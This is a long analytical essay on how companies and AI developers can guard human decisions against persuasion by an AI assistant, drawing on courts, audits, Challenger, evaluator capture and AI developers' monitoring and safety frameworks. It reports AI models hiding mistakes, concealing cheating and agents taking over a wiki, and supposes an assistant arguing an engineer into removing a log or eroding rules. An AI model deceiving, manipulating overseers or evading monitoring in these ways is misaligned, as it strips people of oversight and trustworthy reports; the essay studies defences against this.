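Courts have begun to consider how judges may use AI. Guidance in the National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts* warns that AI-generated material could arguably count as outside information that improperly enters a judge's decision. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts AI as an aid to preliminary research or drafting, but not as a replacement for a judge's own discernment. The model code already has a procedure that might suit consulting a chatbot. A judge may get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert if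 she tells the parties who the expert is and what the advice will cover, and lets them respond to it.

### How well the rules work

People break isolation rules fairly often. Cheryl Thomas's 2010 study of English and Welsh juries found that 12% of jurors in high-profile cases admitted looking up their case online, compared with 5% in other cases. The true figures may be higher, since some jurors may not have admitted their misconduct. Telling jurors to disregard something they have already heard is also unreliable. A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after such an instruction.

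Recusal often depends on someone's opinion of his own impartiality. Brent Benjamin, a judge on West Virginia's highest court, refused to step aside from a coal company's appeal, although its chief executive had spent about $3 million supporting his election. He then voted with a 3–2 majority to throw out a $50 million verdict against the company. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that he should have stepped aside because the risk of bias was too great, though it didn't question his sincerity. The engineer would also sincerely deny that the assistant had influenced her improperly, so a company should base recusal on something it can check, such as whether she spent hours discussing the proposal privately with the assistant.

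The evidence on auditor rotation is mixed. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. In 2016, Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that quality improved in an auditor's last three-year term, when reappointment was no longer possible. Quality may be lower after a change because new auditors know too little about the company, or because they go easy on a client they hope to keep. If the second explanation is right, reviewers should serve a single, non-renewable term.

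In the United States, the partner in charge of an audit must change every five years, but the audit firm can stay. In 2017, Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans found no clear change in how often accounts contained misstatements after a new partner took over. Companies did, however, discover and announce more past errors, which suggests that a new partner can notice what a predecessor had come to accept.

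Rotation also failed to prevent one of Europe's largest frauds. The Italian dairy company Parmalat had to replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999, but Grant Thornton's Italian affiliate continued to audit some subsidiaries, including one that claimed to have almost €4 billion in a bank account that didn't exist. A similar problem could arise if a company rotates its human reviewers but keeps the same AI assistant. Each new reviewer would depend on the assistant to explain the system's history, so the company would need to keep a record of that history that the assistant didn't write.

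Required second opinions may change few decisions. In a randomized trial at 34 Latin American hospitals, published in 2004, Fernando Althabe and colleagues had doctors at half of the hospitals consult a second doctor before any non-emergency cesarean section. The rate of cesareans fell by about 7% relative to the other hospitals, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. The second doctor worked at the same hospital and probably shared many of its habits.

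The evidence for waiting periods is better, though it doesn't come from studies of persuasion. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that American laws delaying handgun purchases by a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Letting people undo a decision seems to do less. American consumers have three days to cancel many door-to-door purchases, but sellers surveyed by the law professor Jeff Sovern reported that few buyers canceled. A company should therefore delay the removal of the log rather than let the engineer reverse it afterward.

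Nobody knows how long the delay should be. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect had mostly faded when researchers measured it again five to ten months later, but that doesn't show how much would have faded in three days. A delay also achieves little if the assistant can keep arguing during it.

### A banker's oath and a reminder

Many professions ask members to swear to their duties. Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to take an oath that includes putting the customer's interests first. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested whether reminding advisers of the oath changed what they recommended. They sent trained visitors to 201 bank branches to pose as customers who wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car despite having €12,000 in savings. Using the savings would normally be better for the customer, but a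 loan would earn the bank more.

Some visitors first asked what the banker's oath was for. Others complained that their own bank cared more about profits than customers, and asked how this bank protected its customers' interests. The rest talked about the car from the start. Each version reached 67 advisers.

| What the visitor mentioned | Advisers who favored the loan | Advisers who stayed neutral |
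|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31 (46.3%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Customers' interests | 24 (35.8%) | 8 (11.9%) |
| The oath | 20 (29.9%) | 12 (17.9%) |

The drop from 31 to 20 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The average balance between recommending the loan and recommending savings hardly moved, because most of the change was toward neutral advice. Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests, since only the oath reminder had a statistically significant effect. But this conclusion is shaky, because the results for the two reminders differ by just four advisers. Dutch policy experts had expected a much larger drop, from 63% of advisers favoring the loan to 37%.

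The study tested a reminder rather than the oath, because the law already required every adviser to swear it. Nearly half of those who got no reminder still favored the loan. A persuader has no reason to remind the engineer of her duties, so the deployment software should do it when she is about to approve a listed change. This would take little effort, but the effect in the study was too small for a reminder to replace a second approval.

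### Refusing to act on an argument one can't answer

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on Slate Star Codex), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common view that a reasonable person should accept a conclusion if she can't find anything wrong with the argument for it. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. Other unorthodox authors seemed just as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

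Alexander argues that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. An argument should therefore count for less the better its source is at defending false claims. Suppose the engineer starts with a 5% chance that removing the log is safe. A human colleague could make a convincing case 90% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it weren't, so hearing one from him should raise her estimate to about 19%. If the assistant could make a convincing case 90% of the time when removal was safe and 80% of the time when it wasn't, hearing one from it should raise her estimate only to 5.6%.

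But the engineer can still look for evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the assistant is, such as another record of its actions on the servers. She only has to avoid acting on the assistant's argument alone.

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and takes this attitude mainly toward notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. The engineer knows her system well, so she might reasonably think his advice is meant for other people. Alexander suspects that clever people are at particular risk because they may never have met an argument they couldn't judge. That is speculation, but an AI system could be the first thing to outargue an expert in her own field.

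People who habitually ignore arguments they can't answer will also ignore true ones. Alexander concedes that people without this habit, though more likely to fall for crackpots, are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. A commenter on his essay brought up *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. Many educated people found the arguments for sterilization convincing. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, without giving reasons. Stubbornness may have served him well, but the campaigners who later turned opinion against sterilization needed listeners who could change their minds.

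A professional rule partly avoids this objection because it restricts what people do and leaves them free to believe what they like. The engineer can become convinced that the log is useless, say so and campaign to change the rule, but she can't remove the log until the rule changes. The objection still has force when waiting for that change does harm.

### A true warning and a plausible exception

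If the assistant correctly warns that attackers are using a flaw in the logging software to steal customers' data, a rule that makes the engineer wait three days would cause serious harm. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working, but they couldn't prove it. NASA's managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection after a private discussion. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

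Demanding proof was dangerous there because the shuttle would fly unless someone proved it unsafe. Refusing to act on an argument is only as safe as what happens if no one acts on it. Keeping the log is usually safe, but not while attackers are exploiting it.

Rules therefore need an emergency procedure, though a persuader will try to use it. The exception for judges is a good model. Judges may have private contact in an emergency, but only if it doesn't touch the substance of the case and they reasonably expect it to give nobody an advantage. They must then promptly tell the other parties. The company could let the engineer switch off the logging at once if she also suspends the assistant and alerts the security team. The suspension would prevent the assistant from using a false warning to act unobserved, and if the attack was real, the assistant would lose a night's work.

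The assistant might instead argue that the rule doesn't apply because the company wrote it to protect records of what happens to customers' data, and this log covers only a test server. That may be true, since every general rule covers some cases its authors would have left out. But if the engineer may set the rule aside whenever she is convinced it serves no purpose, it gives no protection against anyone who can convince her.

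Someone else should therefore decide on exceptions, preferably someone who hasn't discussed the case with the assistant. The company can also require the engineer to propose the exception as a change to the rule, in this case "logs on test servers don't need approval", and wait until the security team accepts it. The team can then check what else the new wording would allow. It may find that the assistant can reach customers' data from the test server. If the exception is sound, the wait does little harm, because nothing about a test server is urgent.

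### When to stop listening

In Caillaud and Tirole's *Consensus building*, group members often gain nothing by cutting off a sponsor whose report is truthful, because they would mostly lose good proposals. A company that distrusts its assistant and forbids it to argue for any changes might likewise lose good proposals if the assistant's reports are truthful.

This reasoning weakens when the report can mislead. Suppose the engineer has a 40% chance of gaining 1 from a change and a 60% chance of losing 1, and studying the report lowers her payoff by 0.1. A truthful report is worth 0.3 to her on average, while rejecting the change without reading the report is worth 0. If the assistant can fool her into accepting a share *d* of the bad changes, the report is worth 0.3 − 0.6*d*, so she does better not to read it when *d* is more than half. If she loses 5 from a bad change instead of 1, that limit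 falls to one in ten.

If she knew how often the assistant fooled her, she could allow for it and wouldn't need a ban. Cutting off contact mainly protects people who underestimate how easily they can be misled. For most decisions, it seems better to let the assistant make its case where others can see it and reply, so that the company still gets the useful information. The company can save outright bans for changes where even a small chance of deception would be too dangerous.

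### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, came to believe that a chatbot called LaMDA was sentient, or able to have feelings. He had been testing it for discriminatory and hateful language, and formed this belief after long conversations with it. He gave managers a document making the case and wanted Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them.

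Lemoine also tried to find LaMDA a lawyer, contacted a congressional committee's staff and published transcripts of the conversations. Google put him on paid leave in June and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

Lemoine was convinced, but he had no authority to decide how Google treated LaMDA, and he didn't persuade the people who did. Google's structure protected that decision from one employee's conviction, but it didn't prevent him from publishing the transcripts without anyone's approval.

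The case provides much less evidence about whether Google's process was good at finding the truth. Most outside researchers who commented also doubted that LaMDA was sentient, but Google had commercial reasons to reach the same conclusion and might have rejected the claim even if it had been true. LaMDA was also a weak test of the process, because Google's managers didn't have to resist a system that could convince most of the people it talked to. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else making such claims.

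### How rules loosen

People can weaken a professional rule without deciding to abandon it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened with the space shuttle's seals, which had shown damage on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers judged the damage acceptable, partly because the shuttle had come back safely, and they used that judgment as the starting point for the next. Most of them believed they were following the rules. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

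The rule on logging could loosen in the same way. At first engineers wait for the security team's approval. After a few harmless changes, they tell the team and go ahead if nobody objects, and later they mention only the changes that seem important. An assistant can bring this about without attacking the rule, by suggesting one reasonable shortcut at a time and citing the last one as a precedent.

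New employees then learn the looser version as normal. In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell asked groups of people in a dark room how far a point of light was moving. The light was still, but in the dark it usually seems to move a few inches. Actors in the groups gave much larger estimates. The researchers replaced the members one at a time, and newcomers kept giving inflated estimates after the last actor had left. The habit disappeared only after several more rounds of replacement.

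It did disappear, though, as people gradually returned to what they saw for themselves. A strict rule about logs can erode in the same way, because an engineer who has never had to investigate an incident notices only that the service is slow. Someone who has investigated one should explain the rule to new staff, using cases where a log mattered. If newcomers ask the assistant instead, they will learn its version of the rule. The company should also count the exceptions it grants each year, because people who approve them one at a time may not notice that they have become routine.

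## Checks on AI developers and their staff

An assistant's version of the rules can spread fastest at the companies that build AI systems, because their staff work all day with the most capable models, often before anyone outside has seen them. Suppose the engineer now works for the company that developed the assistant, and the log records what the company's newest model does on its servers. That model wrote the change she is approving. The security reviewer uses it to look for flaws in code, and their manager reads its summaries of their work. The engineer and the reviewer can give separate verdicts, as a good approval rule requires, and still both depend on the same model.

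### One model in every department

Anthropic is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models, according to its *When AI builds itself*. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude produces code faster than people can check it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now delays the rest of the work. A company in this position can let people review less carefully, which makes rubber-stamping more likely, or let a model do more of the reviewing, in which case copies of the same model may be both writing and reviewing the code.

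Committee members who consult the same AI adviser share its mistakes. Staff at an AI developer are more exposed because the model also runs experiments and reports the results, so it can influence engineers who haven't asked it for advice. If it leaves a failed test out of a summary, everyone who reads the summary will be missing the same fact, so they won't discover the omission by talking to each other.

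In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behavior by its models. According to the Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the cases included models that hid mistakes from users and an unreleased model that told an agent in training to conceal its cheating. OpenAI cautioned that these cases don't show how common such behavior is. They also involved concealment rather than persuading an employee to make a decision.

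Staff at AI developers may resist manipulation better than most people, because they see models fail every day. The students in Jones and colleagues' quiz experiments gave in much less often to an advisor whose errors they had seen. Nobody else at Google is known to have shared Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient. But LaMDA was far weaker than current models, and staff can learn only from errors that have been found.

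### When Claude rates Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research its models do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for outsiders to follow what happens inside AI companies. It counts Claude as "leading" a task when the model can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

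The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did. A separate Claude model turned these findings into ratings on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

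The check therefore relies on the AI systems it is meant to check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged both the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A separate judge helps if the first model made careless errors, but it helps less if both models tend to give Claude credit for work that a person closely directed.

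Such a tendency could substantially change the results. The ratings put more than 90% of the work at "collaborates" or above. If Claude wrongly promoted one in ten collaborative tasks to "leads", the true share of "leads" tasks would be about 19% instead of 26%. Claude could also have erred in the other direction, and nothing suggests that it skewed the ratings on purpose. People could estimate how often they disagree with Claude, to within about five percentage points, by rating 400 randomly chosen tasks without seeing its answers. They would have to work from the original records, because a summary by Claude could have the same bias.

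Anthropic's figures on overseeing its agents raise a similar problem. An automated monitor examines each action before it happens, and a second system reviews the agents' activity afterward. According to Mint, the second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so people see roughly one in every one to two million by this route. Machines choose those 50, so adding 50 more picked at random each week would give people some evidence that no model had selected.

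### What the rules on manipulation protect

Developers and governments have written rules about manipulative AI. These rules can restrict what a model does, protect its users, or protect the developer's decisions about the model.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model needs extra safeguards. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies the level to models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, adding to the risk of severe harm. Google describes the level as exploratory.

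Google classifies manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses the model against other people. The required safeguards against misuse apply to external releases of a model, but not to use by Google's own staff. Google relies on background checks and access restrictions to guard against misuse by insiders. None of this covers the engineer's case, in which the assistant did the persuading without anyone misusing it.

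Another part of Google's framework comes closer. It covers models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. For these models, Google also assesses high-risk internal use and may monitor their reasoning. These measures could catch an assistant that secretly disables a log. It is less clear that they would catch one that asks an engineer to remove the log, gives her true reasons and waits for her approval.

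OpenAI has changed its position on persuasion risk more than once. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It reserved the highest rating for a model that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would not further develop a model that still had that rating after safeguards, so the rule restricted the company's internal work.

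OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked categories to three, dropping persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks to research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

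OpenAI again addressed harmful manipulation in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which show up as patterns across many accounts, but monitoring after release comes too late if the model has influenced the decision to release it. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

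The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must assess and reduce four systemic risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The Code's description of this risk includes manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, and those decision-makers could plausibly include an AI company's executives. OpenAI's description mentions election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion but not individual decision-makers.

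The AI Act has, since February 2025, banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on sale. It is therefore unclear how far the ban applies to an assistant that a developer uses to build its next model.

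| Rule | Limits the model | Protects users and the public | Protects the developer's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation level | Yes, once a model reaches it | Yes, through safeguards on outside release | Through background checks and access limits only |
| OpenAI's current rules | Yes, through its rules for model behavior | Yes, mostly by monitoring after release | In some cases, if a model circumvents oversight |
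| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the assessed risk is too high | Yes | Possibly, as high-stakes decision-makers |
| EU ban on manipulative systems | Yes | Yes, against significant harm | Doubtful for research use |

The last column is the weakest. Several of these rules could apply to a model that manipulates its developer's staff, but none of them sets how many people must agree before the company removes a log or turns off a monitor.

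AI developers already use collective checks to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. OpenAI lists approval by several parties among its protections for unreleased weights, and Google's higher security levels may include measures to stop any one person from getting access to weights on their own. A developer could apply the same kind of rule to a short list of oversight decisions, such as deleting records of a model's actions, turning off monitoring, relaxing a safety threshold or releasing a model.

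Such a rule should apply without anyone deciding which cases need it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company may review decisions with an internal Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a board committee. If the review is optional, a persuader can try to convince whoever decides whether to hold it. OpenAI's new process for reporting misbehavior has a similar weak point. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that researchers send cases to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further.

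### What outside evaluators can see and say

People who don't work for the developer are less likely to have had their view of a model shaped by the model itself. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the 26% figure. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that even Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has argued for continued rapid development, said AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

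An assessment that fall suggests how this might work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR used internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

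Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic therefore couldn't change those conclusions, but readers can't properly check them without the missing evidence.

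In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Neither review could block Anthropic's decisions, but directors, reporters and officials can question the company about a public disagreement.

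The dispute over the February report also shows why evaluators need evidence from several sources. The report relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of Anthropic's models. METR considered the survey weak because of its sample size and wording, and because people have difficulty judging how AI affects their work. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Interviews with staff therefore provide evidence that no AI system wrote, although staff's use of AI can still influence their answers.

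Even an outsider's analysis can depend on the model under examination. Kwa, a METR researcher, published an analysis of Anthropic's figures on research speed and noted that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had checked the mathematics but no second person had. This was a personal post, and other people at METR disagreed with it, but an embedded evaluator under time pressure could easily rely on the model in the same way for an official report. Having another company's model check the work would be safer, and having a second person check it would be safer still.

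### Who pays and who can overrule

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. The table compares these checks with embedded evaluators.

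| Check | Who can overrule or end it | Who pays | Evidence that AI did not prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by ignoring findings or withdrawing access | Depends on the arrangement | Interviews, and original records if evaluators choose them |
| Illinois audits | The state, by changing the law | Probably the developer | Only if auditors insist on original records |
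| Auditor under the accord | The developer, by leaving the accord | Probably the developer | Same as for the Illinois audits |
| Board committee under the accord | The full board or whoever controls it | The developer | Only if directors question staff and see records themselves |

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But companies have given it access, along with credit for using their models, and an evaluator whose work depends on access has a reason not to upset the company that grants it.

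An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned some factories to a system in which auditors were paid fixed fees from a central fund, did not choose their clients, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

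The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. It also dealt with smoke and wastewater, which a second auditor can remeasure. It is much harder to measure whether a model has influenced a company's decisions. Even so, AI developers could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators and has some of their work repeated.

Unlike evaluators, a board committee can formally overrule managers. But a board's authority depends on staff who may side with the manager it is trying to check. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days with a largely new board. AI played no known part in this, but if staff also rely on a model that favors a quick release, the directors may hear the same view from everyone they ask.

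### Capture by a shared outlook

Economists have long warned that regulators can end up serving the industry they regulate. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation designed mainly for their own benefit, offering votes and money in return. In AI, a company might offer an evaluator future work or a job. Rules on pay and recusal can limit this kind of influence because payments and jobs can be traced.

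The legal scholar James Kwak described a less visible form of capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis could have come to share the banks' outlook without any bribe or promise, while sincerely saying that they were serving the public. People adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, think have higher status, or know socially. These influences matter most when the issue is complicated and the evidence doesn't clearly favor one side.

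Embedded evaluators are exposed to all three influences. They may sit beside the company's researchers, admire them and have worked with them before. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, and METR's disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. But when an evaluator comes to agree with the developer after six months, it is hard to tell whether they have absorbed its outlook or learned something. Continued disagreement doesn't prove independent judgment either, since the evaluator may just be stubborn.

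Evaluators may also come to share a developer's outlook by using its AI model to search records and draft findings. They may adopt the model's standards for what counts as a serious problem, even if they have no friends at the company. The developer might not intend this or even know about it. The model could thus capture both the evaluators and the company's own staff at the same time.

One remedy is to have several overseers with different interests. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort used a mathematical model in 1999 to show that dividing regulatory powers can help prevent capture. A regulator who knows only part of the relevant information about a firm has less to offer it by keeping quiet. In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite had proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in negotiations. A firm would then also have to win over a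 group whose supporters want something else.

The benefit of having several overseers depends on what they share. Suppose each of three has a 30% chance of being captured, and one who isn't captured is enough to expose a bad decision. If their risks are independent, all three are captured about 3% of the time. If half of each one's risk comes from relying on the same model, the common-cause formula used for second approvals gives about 15%. Anthropic's plan to invite several organizations is therefore better than relying on one, but they should differ in funding, background and the tools they use. Each should also have its own part to examine, since otherwise each may assume that another has looked at it.

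Overseers whose interests strongly oppose a developer's are harder to win over, but the developer will also be less willing to show them anything. A rival developer would be hard to flatter and would know where to look, yet Anthropic redacted its evidence to keep it from other developers. A government agency can see confidential material, but its interests change when the government does. A consumer group or insurer may have suitable interests but lack the expertise to read the records, and would be tempted to ask a model for help.

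Some of the most effective checks have come from people without access to a company's internal records. The Business Times notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and that company officials had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it hadn't considered the episode a security incident. These outsiders didn't need the company's permission to publish, but they could find only what was visible outside it. If an engineer deletes a log on an internal server, only someone with access to the company's records can report it.
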